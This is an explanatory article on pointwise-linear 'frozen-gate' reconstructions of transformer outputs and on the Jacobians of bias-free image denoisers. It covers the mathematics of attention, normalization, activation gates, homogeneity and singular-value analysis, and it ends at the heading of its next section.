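# Exact linear reconstructions of a transformer's output with its gates held constant

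## Linear maps, Jacobians and the nonlinear parts of a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current large language models. It takes a sequence of text fragments, called tokens, and computes a score for every token that could come next. The computation as a whole is nonlinear, so doubling the input numbers does not double the output numbers. Most of it, though, consists of matrix multiplications and additions, and each nonlinear step computes a factor from the input and multiplies another signal by it. Running the network on one sentence, recording these factors and holding them constant leaves a linear computation. If the network adds no constants of its own, this computation reduces to one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding the results gives the network's output for that sentence to within rounding error.

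Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, held the gates constant in several language models with public weights, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. He built on earlier work on image denoisers and very small transformers. With the gates held constant, the output for a fixed input is exactly a matrix times that input. What can we learn from this matrix about how the network works?

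### Linear and affine maps

A function $f$ from vectors to vectors is linear if $f(\alpha x + \beta y) = \alpha f(x) + \beta f(y)$ for all vectors $x, y$ and all numbers $\alpha, \beta$. Every such function is multiplication by a fixed matrix, $f(x) = Ax$. An affine map adds a constant vector $b$, called a bias in machine learning, so that $f(x) = Ax + b$. The difference matters here because $Ax$ is exactly the sum of one contribution from each entry of $x$, while $b$ does not depend on $x$.

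Composing two linear maps gives another linear map, whose matrix is the product of their matrices. A hundred purely linear layers can therefore compute only what a single linear layer can. Networks need a nonlinearity between layers to avoid becoming what *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) calls a "deep linear classifier".

### Embeddings and the residual stream

A language model stores one learned vector, the embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and starts by looking up the embeddings of its input tokens. Embeddings have 512 entries in the original transformer, a translation model introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), and 3,072 in Llama 3.2 3B.

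From then on each position in the sequence carries a vector, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream:

$$x^{\text{final}} = x^{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\text{layers}} (\text{what each layer adds}).$$

Transformer layers alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position separately. To get the next-token scores, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position, called the output embedding, by an "unembedding" matrix. Adding each layer's output to the residual stream is linear, so the nonlinearities are inside the layers and in the normalization steps around them.

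### Attention

An attention layer multiplies each position's vector $x_i$ by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$. The dot product of one position's query with another's key, divided by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, is a score for that pair. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. Position $i$ receives the weighted sum of the values, passed through an output matrix $W_O$:

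$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j .$$

In a language model, a mask sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, so their weights are zero and each position depends only on itself and earlier positions. A layer runs several of these units, called heads, in parallel (eight in the original transformer). Vaswani and colleagues describe stacking the heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results.

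The input vectors appear in the formula both inside and outside the softmax. Inside, they are multiplied together and exponentiated, and both operations are nonlinear. Outside, they pass only through $W_V$, a weighted sum and $W_O$. All of the nonlinearity is therefore in $A_{ij}$, a single number for each pair of positions, and for fixed $A_{ij}$ the head is a linear map.

A gate is a number that the network computes from the input and uses to multiply another signal. Attention weights and the inverses of normalization denominators are gates in this sense, although engineers mostly use the word for activation functions.

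### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Vaswani and colleagues rescaled the vector after each addition to the stream. The models that Elhage and colleagues describe do it at the start of each layer, so that the stream itself stays a plain sum. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, had proposed the operation a year before the transformer, with recurrent networks mainly in mind. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a learned gain $g$ and a learned shift $b$:

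$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + b .$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Batch normalization estimates its mean and standard deviation from training data and keeps them fixed at test time, whereas LayerNorm computes them from each input vector, so its divisor changes with the input.

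Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that the subtraction of the mean was dispensable and removed it, along with the shift:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^2 + \epsilon}} .$$

They measured quality comparable to LayerNorm's with 7 to 64 percent less running time, depending on the model. Llama is among the language models that adopted RMSNorm, as *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) notes. (Golden's formula has the square root of the variance in the denominator, which is loose for RMSNorm, since RMSNorm never subtracts a mean.)

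Subtracting the mean is linear, so the only nonlinear part of LayerNorm or RMSNorm is the division. The gate is one over the square root, a single number for the whole vector. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) uses the linearity of centering to replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm where it directly follows a linear layer, by moving the centering into that layer's weights. Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of their small models for a similar reason because, they argued, "up to a variable scaling" it merges into the neighbouring weights. LayerNorm also adds a constant shift, which remains when the gate is fixed.

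### MLPs and their activation functions

The original MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix that makes it longer (from 512 entries to 2,048), applies a simple function $\phi$ to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix that brings it back to its old length:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\, \phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 .$$

Here $\phi$ is the activation function. Vaswani and colleagues used ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. GELU and Swish are similar but smooth. All three multiply a number $z$ by a factor that depends on $z$. SwiGLU works on the whole vector and uses two matrices, $W$ and $V$, in place of the single $W_1$.

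| Activation | Formula | Gate | Values of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, z)$ | 1 if $z > 0$, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 |
| GELU | $z\,\Phi(z)$ | $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$ | between 0 and 1 |
| Swish | $z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\beta z)$ | $\text{sigmoid}(\beta z) = 1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$ | between 0 and 1 |
| SwiGLU | $\text{Swish}(Wx) \odot Vx$ | $\text{Swish}(Wx)$ | from about −0.28 upward, without limit (for $\beta = 1$) |

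Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the difference between the first two rows as weighting inputs by their magnitude instead of gating them by their sign. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) found Swish through an automated search over candidate formulas, described in *Searching for Activation Functions*. Swish approaches ReLU as its parameter $\beta$ grows, and equals $z/2$ at $\beta = 0$, where the gate is one half everywhere.

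Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested SwiGLU as a replacement for the usual activation. With $W_2$ in front, and with no bias terms, the layer is

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{SwiGLU}}(x) = W_2\,\big(\text{Swish}(Wx) \odot Vx\big).$$

Shazeer shortened the hidden vectors from 3,072 entries to 2,048 to keep the parameter count the same despite the extra matrix, and trained each variant to fill in missing stretches of text. After 524,288 steps, the log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.677 for ReLU, 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GEGLU, the same design with GELU in the gate. He had no explanation for the improvement and attributed it to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons as poorly understood, and lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU.

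Golden's papers give Qwen 3's activation as Swish and Gemma 3's as GELU, which can mislead. According to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), the Qwen 3 report specifies SwiGLU for its dense models, and the Gemma configuration it tests uses GEGLU. In a plain Swish layer the gate and the signal come from the same number $z$, whereas in SwiGLU they come from different matrices. By the usual convention, the entire output of Swish is the gate in SwiGLU, and $Vx$ is the signal.

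### Piecewise linear and pointwise linear

Each of these parts is a linear map when its gate is fixed, or an affine map if it has a bias. The gate's behavior determines how far from the original input that map stays correct.

ReLU's gate is 1 at $z = 2$ and at every other positive number, so ReLU multiplies by 1 throughout that region. A piecewise linear function equals a fixed linear map within each region, and the map can differ between regions. The same reasoning applies to entire ReLU networks. Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, write the output of such a network for an image $y$ as $A_y y + b_y$, where $A_y$ and $b_y$ change only when some ReLU switches on or off. They call $b_y$ the net bias, and it is zero in networks without additive constants.

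At the same point, $z = 2$, Swish with $\beta = 1$ has a gate of 0.881 and an output of 1.762. With the gate frozen, multiplying by 0.881 gives the correct output at $z = 2$. It gives 1.850 at $z = 2.1$, where Swish gives 1.871, and −1.762 at $z = -2$, where Swish gives −0.238. This is pointwise linearity, in which the linear map matches the function at one input but is not guaranteed to match it at any other, however close. Attention weights and normalization denominators also shift with every small change in the input, so a transformer that contains them is only pointwise linear. The first version of Golden's paper uses "locally linear" in its title and "local linearity" throughout the text. The revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, uses the more accurate "pointwise" instead.

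### The Jacobian and homogeneity

The Jacobian of a function $f$ at an input $x$ is the matrix of its partial derivatives, with entries $J_{ij} = \partial f_i / \partial x_j$. It describes sensitivity, the change in the output that follows a small change $\delta$ in the input:

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\delta .$$

A transformer has one such matrix for each input token. In Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072, or about 9.4 million numbers.

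The Jacobian times the input, $J(x)\,x$, need not equal $f(x)$. They are equal for a linear function $f(x) = Ax$, because its Jacobian is $A$. For Swish at $z = 2$, the slope is 1.091, which is larger than the gate because raising $z$ also raises the gate. Multiplying the slope by the input gives 2.18, but the true output is 1.76.

A function is homogeneous of degree one if multiplying its input by any positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c$, that is, $f(cx) = c f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ and setting $c = 1$ gives $J(x)\,x = f(x)$ wherever the derivative exists, so the ordinary Jacobian reproduces the output exactly with no gates frozen. ReLU networks without biases are homogeneous of degree one.

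Transformers do not, and their parts miss it in different ways:

- RMSNorm cancels the scale of its input. Zhang and Sennrich derive this from the identity $\text{RMS}(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\text{RMS}(x)$. Apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, doubling $x$ changes nothing, and the differentiation above gives $J(x)\,x = 0$. The ordinary Jacobian of a normalization step, applied to the step's own input, reconstructs nothing at all.
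- A gated layer with ReLU in place of Swish multiplies two quantities that both grow with the input. Its output grows by $c^2$, and $J(x)\,x$ is twice the true value. SwiGLU comes close to this wherever its gates are large.
- GELU has no degree of any kind. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) contains a proof that rescaling GELU's input amounts to rescaling its output, for all inputs at once, only if the factor is 1.

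Golden differentiates the network with its gates frozen and calls the resulting matrices the "detached Jacobian," after the software command that makes a program treat a number as constant when it takes derivatives. "Frozen-gate map" is a plainer name for these matrices, and it avoids suggesting that they contain the network's true derivatives.

### Singular values and stable rank

Nobody can read nine million numbers. The usual way to get a grip on a large matrix is the singular value decomposition, which factors it as $A = U S V^{T}$. The columns $v_i$ of $V$ are the right singular vectors, and the columns $u_i$ of $U$ are the left singular vectors. All have length one, and within each set they are perpendicular to one another. $S$ is zero except on its diagonal, where it holds the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. Applied to an input, the matrix does the following, in the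 form Mohan and colleagues use for their denoisers:

$$A x = \sum_i s_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\,u_i .$$

Each term measures how much of the input lies along $v_i$, scales that amount by $s_i$, and writes it to the output in the direction $u_i$. In a frozen-gate matrix, the right singular vectors $v_i$ are therefore directions in the input token's embedding space, and the left singular vectors $u_i$ are directions in the output embedding space. If $s_i$ is zero, the matrix discards the part of the input along $v_i$.

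The stable rank counts, roughly, how many of these directions matter:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_1^2} .$$

Ten equal singular values give a stable rank of 10. Singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.03 but an ordinary rank of 4, because the ordinary rank counts every nonzero singular value. Golden uses the stable rank to measure how many dimensions a layer effectively works in.

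The stable rank depends only on the matrix, but the output also depends on the input. A direction with singular value 10 contributes only 0.1 if $v_i \cdot x$ is 0.01, while a direction with singular value 1 contributes 5 if $v_i \cdot x$ is 5. So even for the input that defined it, a matrix with a stable rank near 1 can produce most of its output through directions with relatively small singular values, which add little to the stable rank.

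## Image denoisers without bias terms, where the ordinary Jacobian is already exact

A denoiser takes an image with random noise added and returns an estimate of the clean image. Mohan and colleagues removed every additive constant from several denoising networks. The networks then kept working at noise levels far outside their training data, and their ordinary Jacobians reproduced their outputs exactly, with no gate frozen. Golden's work on language models, many of which also have linear layers without biases, builds on the second property.

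### One matrix and one constant

Write the noisy image as a list $y$ of pixel values. A ReLU network with one hidden layer computes $W_1 y + b_1$, replaces the negative entries with zero, and applies $W_2$ and $b_2$. Replacing negative entries with zero is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix $R$ that has a 1 for every positive entry and a 0 for every other. So

$$f(y) = W_2 R\,(W_1 y + b_1) + b_2 = \underbrace{W_2 R W_1}_{A_y}\, y + \underbrace{W_2 R\, b_1 + b_2}_{b_y}.$$

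The same form holds for deeper networks. $A_y$ is then the product of all the weight matrices and masks, and the net bias $b_y$ is the sum of the layers' biases, each transformed by the layers after it. Both depend on $y$, because $y$ determines the masks.

$A_y$ is also the ordinary Jacobian. A small enough change in $y$ flips no sign, so the masks stay as they are and the derivative passes straight through them. (The exception is an input that puts some entry at exactly zero, where ReLU has no derivative.)

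Every term of $b_y$ contains one of the additive constants, so setting them all to zero makes $b_y$ vanish and leaves $f(y) = A_y y$. Scaling gives the same result. Multiplying $y$ by a positive number $c$ changes no signs in a network without constants, so the masks stay the same and $f(cy) = c f(y)$. Mohan and colleagues prove this for any feedforward ReLU network without biases, and note that it also holds with skip connections, which add or append the output of an earlier layer. Euler's identity then gives $J(y)\,y = f(y)$, as it does for any network that is homogeneous of degree one, whatever its layers.

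### A network with two inputs

Without biases, a network that adds the outputs of two hidden units with weights $(1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$ computes $\max(0, y_1 - y_2) + \max(0, y_1 + y_2)$. The table shows the calculation for two inputs, first without biases and then with a bias of 1 in each hidden unit.

| Input | Bias | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Output | Jacobian | Jacobian times input | Net bias |
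|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0 | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | 6 | (2, 0) | 6 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | (−2, 4) | (0, 4) | 4 | (1, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 1 | (3, 5) | (3, 5) | 8 | (2, 0) | 6 | 2 |
| (1, 3) | 1 | (−1, 5) | (0, 5) | 5 | (1, 1) | 4 | 1 |

Without biases, the Jacobian $(2, 0)$ is correct for every input with $y_1 > |y_2|$, a wedge extending infinitely from the origin. At $(3.1, 0.8)$, for instance, multiplying the Jacobian by the input gives 6.2, the true output.

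With biases, the Jacobian times the input falls short of the output by 2 in one region and by 1 in the other. The output also no longer scales with the input, so doubling $(3, 1)$ raises the output from 8 to 14 instead of 16. Scaling the input can also flip a gate. The first hidden unit is on at $(1, 1.5)$ but off at $(4, 6)$.

The zero in $(2, 0)$ arises because the input $y_2$ enters both hidden units with opposite signs and its effects cancel. The Jacobian gives the correct total but does not show the cancellation.

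### Failure outside the training range

Mohan and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. They trained four types of network to minimize the squared error:

- DnCNN, a stack of 20 convolutional layers
- a small recurrent network that processes its own output repeatedly
- a U-Net, which works at several resolutions
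- a simplified DenseNet, whose blocks also receive the original noisy image and the output of earlier blocks

Each denoiser came in two versions, identical except for the additive constants. Training used 400 photographs from the Berkeley Segmentation Dataset, and testing used 68 others. The training ranges for $\sigma$ included 0 to 10, 0 to 30, 0 to 55 and 0 to 100.

Both versions did well at noise levels within the training range. Outside it, the networks with biases got much worse in all four architectures, while the bias-free ones kept working. In one example, both versions of DnCNN were trained only on noise up to $\sigma = 10$ and tested on an image with $\sigma = 90$. The network with biases failed badly, while the bias-free one did about as well as the best denoisers of the time.

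The decomposition into $A_y$ and $b_y$ suggests a reason. The part that the network removes from an image is

$$y - f(y) = (I - A_y)\,y - b_y ,$$

and for a good denoiser it should be about as large as the noise. When Mohan and colleagues trained on the full range, $b_y$ stayed small throughout. When they trained on 0 to 55 or 0 to 30, $b_y$ was small inside the range and exploded beyond it, just where performance collapsed. The networks were removing far less than the noise that was there.

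A growing net bias and a falling score could share some other cause, so the stronger evidence is the comparison between the two versions, where removing the constants removed the failure. Mohan and colleagues conclude that the bias prevents generalization, but that its absence doesn't fully explain why the bias-free networks generalize so well. Homogeneity alone can't explain it, because it only relates an image with noise $\sigma$ to a brighter image with noise $c\sigma$, in which both the picture and the noise are multiplied by $c$. If the noise rises from 10 to 90 while the picture stays the same, the bias-free network still has to cope with what amounts to a very low-contrast picture.

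The benefit carried over to uniform noise. On images with both blur and noise, bias-free networks generalized across noise levels at a fixed blur but not across blur levels. *Learning to reconstruct from saturated data* (2026) describes a similar case for signals with clipped peaks. A U-Net with biases couldn't reconstruct a signal at a tenth of its original amplitude, and removing the biases improved the reconstruction.

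### The divisor in batch normalization

Batch normalization subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. Mohan and colleagues removed the mean and the shift, which are additive constants, and kept the scaling.

After training, batch normalization divides by a stored constant, so the divisor adds no term to the derivative. Markou (2026) explains this in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* for a newer network with the same kind of normalization. During training, the divisor is computed from the current batch, so the network is homogeneous only when it uses the stored value.

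Batch normalization uses a stored divisor at inference, so this gate is in effect already frozen. LayerNorm computes its divisor from each input, so in a transformer the gate has to be frozen deliberately. Markou reports that a single LayerNorm raised the relative error in $f(cy) = c f(y)$ from below $10^{-4}$ to about 0.9.

### Rows as filters

The $i$-th output pixel is the dot product of the $i$-th row of $A_y$ and the noisy image $y$, $f(y)_i = \sum_j A_y(i,j)\,y_j$. Each row therefore has one weight per input pixel and can be displayed as an image.

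Mohan and colleagues found that the weights in each row of the Jacobian sum to one, so each output pixel is a weighted average of the noisy pixels, though a few weights are negative. In smooth areas, the average covers a wide neighborhood. Near an edge, it stays on one side, which avoids blurring the edge. The neighborhoods grow as the noise increases.

Engineers have designed filters by hand to do this for decades. The Wiener filter, from 1950, also averages over larger areas when there is more noise, but it averages the same way everywhere in the image, which blurs fine detail. The bias-free networks learned an adaptive version through training alone. The Jacobian's rows are still used as a diagnostic. *JaRS* (2026) uses their sums to locate regions of an image that an image generator has memorized from its training data.

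### Effective dimensionality and the error of the denoiser

Mohan and colleagues also computed the singular value decomposition of $A_y$ for patches of 40 by 40 pixels, where the matrix is 1,600 by 1,600. For ten photographs with noise at $\sigma = 50$, most singular values were close to zero. The left and right singular vectors that belonged to the larger values were nearly the same, $u_i \approx v_i$, which makes the matrix approximately symmetric. The network's action is then close to

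$$f(y) \approx \sum_i s_i\,(v_i \cdot y)\,v_i .$$

The network keeps some part of the image's component along $v_i$ and outputs it in the same direction. It approximately projects the image onto a small subspace, which Mohan and colleagues call the signal subspace. When displayed as images, the vectors $v_i$ with large singular values show features of the photograph, while those with singular values near zero look like unstructured noise.

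To measure the size of this subspace they pass pure noise $n$ through the matrix. Rotating Gaussian noise leaves it Gaussian with the same variance, so $V^T n$ has variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. The singular values then scale each coordinate, and $U$ rotates the result without changing its length:

$$E\|A_y n\|^2 = \sigma^2 \sum_i s_i^2 = \sigma^2 d, \qquad d = \sum_i s_i^2 .$$

They call $d$ the effective dimensionality. For an exact projection onto $k$ dimensions, $k$ singular values equal 1, the rest are 0, and $d = k$. (The stable rank is $d$ divided by the largest squared singular value, so the two agree when the largest singular value is 1.)

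Averaged over images, $d$ fell roughly as $1/\sigma$, so the network keeps fewer features as the noise increases. The subspaces are nested, with those for low noise containing more than 95 percent of the axes of those for high noise. The subspaces also contain almost all of the clean image, measured by the fraction of its squared length that remains after projection.

These findings together predict how the error grows with the noise. Write $y = x + n$, with $x$ the clean image. Because $x$ lies almost entirely in the subspace, $A_y x \approx x$, and only the noise that passes through remains:

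$$E\|A_y(x+n) - x\|^2 \approx E\|A_y n\|^2 \approx \sigma^2 d \approx \sigma^2 \cdot \frac{\alpha}{\sigma} = \alpha\sigma ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the constant of proportionality. A projection onto a fixed subspace would have an error proportional to $\sigma^2$, so doubling the noise would quadruple the error. Here it only doubles it. The usual quality score for denoisers, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), is a logarithm of the inverse squared error in decibels. On that scale the prediction is a slope of one half: noise ten times stronger lowers the input score by 20 decibels and the output score by 10. The measured curves have this slope.

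The derivation is approximate because it averages over the noise as if $A_y$ were fixed, although $A_y$ changes with the noise. The agreement with the measured slope is some evidence that this doesn't matter much.

### The Jacobian of the best possible denoiser

In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues asked whether such networks learn about images in general or about their training set. Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and applying a denoiser repeatedly, so a denoiser that has memorized its training images will reproduce them. The team trained pairs of bias-free U-Nets on sets of face photographs with no image in common, then generated images with both networks in a pair, starting from the same noise.

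When trained on 100 or fewer images, each network produced near-copies of its own training images. When trained on 100,000 images each, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that resembled nothing in either training set, although a few pairs diverged partway through generation. This similarity makes it much more plausible that the findings from one network's Jacobian are not specific to a single training run.

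Treating the Jacobian as symmetric, they diagonalize it into eigenvectors $e_k$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ and write

$$f(y) = \sum_k \lambda_k(y)\,\big(y \cdot e_k(y)\big)\,e_k(y).$$

The network expresses the image in a basis adapted to that image and multiplies each coefficient by a shrinkage factor $\lambda_k$. For images of faces, the basis vectors oscillate along contours and across smooth regions, with higher frequencies at smaller $\lambda_k$. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call this a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis.

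For denoisers there is also a theoretical answer to the question of what the Jacobian should be. The denoiser with the smallest possible squared error returns the posterior mean, $f^*(y) = E[x \mid y]$, which is the average of all clean images weighted by how probable each is given $y$. Moving $y$ slightly changes these weights. Under Gaussian noise the relative change in the weight of a candidate $x$, per unit of movement in $y$, is $(x - E[x \mid y])/\sigma^2$. Multiplying by $x$ and averaging gives the derivative of the mean:

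$$\nabla f^*(y) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,E\big[x\,(x - E[x \mid y])^T \,\big|\, y\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\text{Cov}[x \mid y].$$

The Jacobian of the best denoiser is the posterior covariance divided by the noise variance. For example, if a single pixel's clean value $x$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 9, and the noise has variance 1, the best denoiser multiplies the noisy value $y$ by 0.9, and the posterior variance of $x$ is also 0.9.

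A covariance matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, which fits Mohan and colleagues' measurements. Its large eigenvalues correspond to directions in which the clean image remains uncertain given the noisy one. The smallest achievable squared error is $\sigma^2$ times the average sum of the eigenvalues. This equals the $\sigma^2 d$ above when each eigenvalue is 0 or 1. For values in between, the denoiser shrinks some of the signal along with the noise, and $d$ doesn't count the resulting error.

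The covariance formula and the exact reconstruction are separate facts. Suppose that every clean image were the same picture $m$. The best denoiser would return $m$ for any input, so its Jacobian would be zero. The posterior covariance would also be zero, so the formula would hold, but the Jacobian times the input would be zero rather than $m$. Exact reconstruction comes from the absence of bias terms, and the matrix gets its statistical meaning from training the network to denoise well. The two are compatible for photographs because, as Mohan and colleagues put it, "a rescaled image is still an image", so a good denoiser should be roughly homogeneous anyway.

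### Tests where the answer is known

Because the true posterior covariance for photographs is unknown, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained denoisers on artificial images for which theory gives at least part of the answer.

One set consisted of smooth regions separated by smooth contours, with a number $\alpha$ for the degree of smoothness. The best achievable error for such images falls as $\sigma^{2\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ when the noise becomes small. The networks came close to this rate at several values of $\alpha$, and their eigenvectors were harmonic patterns of the kind that earlier mathematical work had shown to be nearly optimal. (Mohan and colleagues' error proportional to $\sigma$ is the rate for $\alpha = 1$.)

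Another set contained images of disks that varied in only five ways: two position coordinates, size, and the brightness of the disk and the background. At low noise, the optimal denoiser's Jacobian has only five eigenvalues that aren't close to zero. The first five eigenvectors of the trained network's Jacobian matched these variations. But the network also preserved other directions, with harmonic patterns along the disk's edge and in the background, and the noise it let through along them made its denoising worse than optimal.

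A third experiment shuffled the pixels of every face in the same way. An ideal denoiser would do just as well as before, since it could unshuffle the image first, but the trained network did much worse than on ordinary faces. The harmonic patterns therefore come partly from the architecture and training, and partly from the images. The disks are the most useful case for interpretability, because the Jacobian showed a specific fault that Kadkhodaie and colleagues could check against a known answer.

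### Newer bias-free designs

Later networks have kept only some of these properties. Markou's network has only 0.82 million parameters and uses a convolutional block from 2022. Trained on noise up to about $\sigma = 64$, it produced a usable image at $\sigma = 200$, with a PSNR of 20 decibels. Markou did not train a version with biases for comparison, so the result is consistent with Mohan and colleagues' explanation but does not test it again.

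In Markou's trained network, the Jacobian $J$ lacked the symmetry that theory predicts. The ratio $\|J - J^T\| / \|J\|$, which is 0 for a symmetric matrix, was 0.93. With the usual root-sum-of-squares norm, a large matrix of unrelated random entries would score about 1.41. The covariance formula requires a symmetric Jacobian, and so does interpreting the network's correction to the image as the slope of a single log-probability function. Markou's figure comes from one network, and Mohan and colleagues compared singular vectors instead, on other architectures and small patches, so it's hard to say how general the asymmetry is. The result does show that a network can be exactly homogeneous and denoise well while its Jacobian is far from the theoretical one.

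The denoiser in *Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024) has a symmetric Jacobian, but that Jacobian does not exactly reconstruct the output. Thiry and Guth define the denoiser through the gradient of a log-probability, which makes the Jacobian symmetric. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues show large-scale features of the image, and those with eigenvalues near zero look like noise. They also removed the biases and cite Mohan and colleagues for the claim that the Jacobian times the input therefore equals the output. But their network uses GELU and group normalization, neither of which is homogeneous of degree one, so removing the biases is not enough. The eigenvectors describe the network's sensitivity but don't add up to its output.

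A more general remedy is to build homogeneity in from outside. For any function $g$ at all, the function

$$f(y) = \|y\|\; g\!\left(\frac{y}{\|y\|}\right)$$

is homogeneous of degree one, since scaling $y$ changes only the factor in front. *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) describes a wrapper that enforces a related and somewhat stronger property around any network. With it, the ordinary Jacobian exactly reconstructs the output of SwinIR, a transformer for image restoration, in spite of its attention and LayerNorm. After training at $\sigma = 25$ only, the wrapped SwinIR had filters that followed edges when tested at $\sigma = 5$. The unwrapped one had diffuse filters and smoothed away too much detail.

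With the wrapper, $J(y)\,y$ equals $f(y)$ exactly for any $g$, so the match gives no information about how $g$ works. The filters are worth examining because of what they look like and because the wrapped network denoises better under the mismatch.

### Diffusion transformers

Newer image generators often use transformers in place of U-Nets. An, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, repeated the eigenvector analysis on a diffusion transformer (DiT) that operates directly on pixels and on a U-Net that requires the same amount of computation. When the number of training images increased from 10 to 100,000, the U-Net's eigenvectors changed from near-copies of the image's shapes to harmonic patterns. The DiT's eigenvectors were sparse and random-looking in both cases.

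Yet the DiT generalized at least as well. With 1,000 or 10,000 training images, the gap between its training and test scores was smaller than the U-Net's, and with 100,000 the two performed about equally. An and colleagues found a better indicator in the attention weights, which concentrated on nearby pixels as the number of training images grew. They then restricted attention to small windows in the first six of twelve layers, which reduced the gap further on several datasets. This intervention is stronger evidence than a visual pattern would be that locality is at least partly a cause of better generalization.

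A nearly optimal denoiser can have a Jacobian far from the one given by the covariance formula, because two functions can be close while their derivatives are far apart. For example, adding $0.01 \sin(100y)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by as much as 1. Training on squared error controls the derivative only indirectly, so good denoising doesn't guarantee a readable Jacobian.

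The evidence on transformers is also mixed. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) reports that the eigenvectors of another diffusion transformer, SiT-B, change during generation and capture larger-scale image structures at lower timesteps. Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2026), in *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, take An and colleagues' result as a sign that harmonic bases may not extend to transformers. They instead average the outer product of a network's output with itself over random initial weights, and use the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix to predict which directions in the data the architecture will learn most easily. Their method applies to both U-Nets and transformers, but it doesn't decompose the output for a given image.

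Even clear eigenvectors do not explain the mechanism that produces them. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026) calls the way standard diffusion models construct their harmonic eigenvectors a "black box", and studies a much simpler denoiser with the same kind of eigenvectors. In that model, a disturbance at one point spreads only along the active contour, and many such local responses combine to produce the oscillating patterns. That explanation came from knowing the model's architecture rather than from the eigenvectors alone.

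### Why these matrices are readable, and how local they are

In Mohan and colleagues' denoisers, $A_y$ is informative largely because the same matrix is valid throughout a region around the image and for every positive multiple of the image, so it correctly predicts the effect of small changes. A transformer's frozen-gate map is not guaranteed to do this, even for the input nearest to the one it was computed from.

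A denoiser's input and output are also both images of the same size, so each row of the Jacobian is itself an image, and comparing the left and right singular vectors makes sense. A language model's input is a set of token embeddings and its output is a vector for predicting the next token, so interpreting the singular vectors takes the further step of translating them into words. A denoiser's Jacobian can be compared with the posterior covariance, but no similar formula gives the correct Jacobian of a next-token predictor with respect to its input embeddings.

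Even so, Mohan and colleagues describe their interpretations as "very local". Small changes to the image change which ReLUs are on, and so change the matrix. DnCNN has 64 channels per pixel in each layer, so a patch of 40 by 40 pixels has about 100,000 ReLUs per layer and nearly two million in total. Adding a different sample of noise to the same photograph will switch some of them on or off. The general findings, such as filters that follow edges and a dimensionality that falls as $1/\sigma$, therefore come from computing matrices for many images and identifying what they have in common. Mohan and colleagues leave the step from these local descriptions to the network's global behavior for future research.

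## Why freezing the gates reproduces a transformer's output exactly

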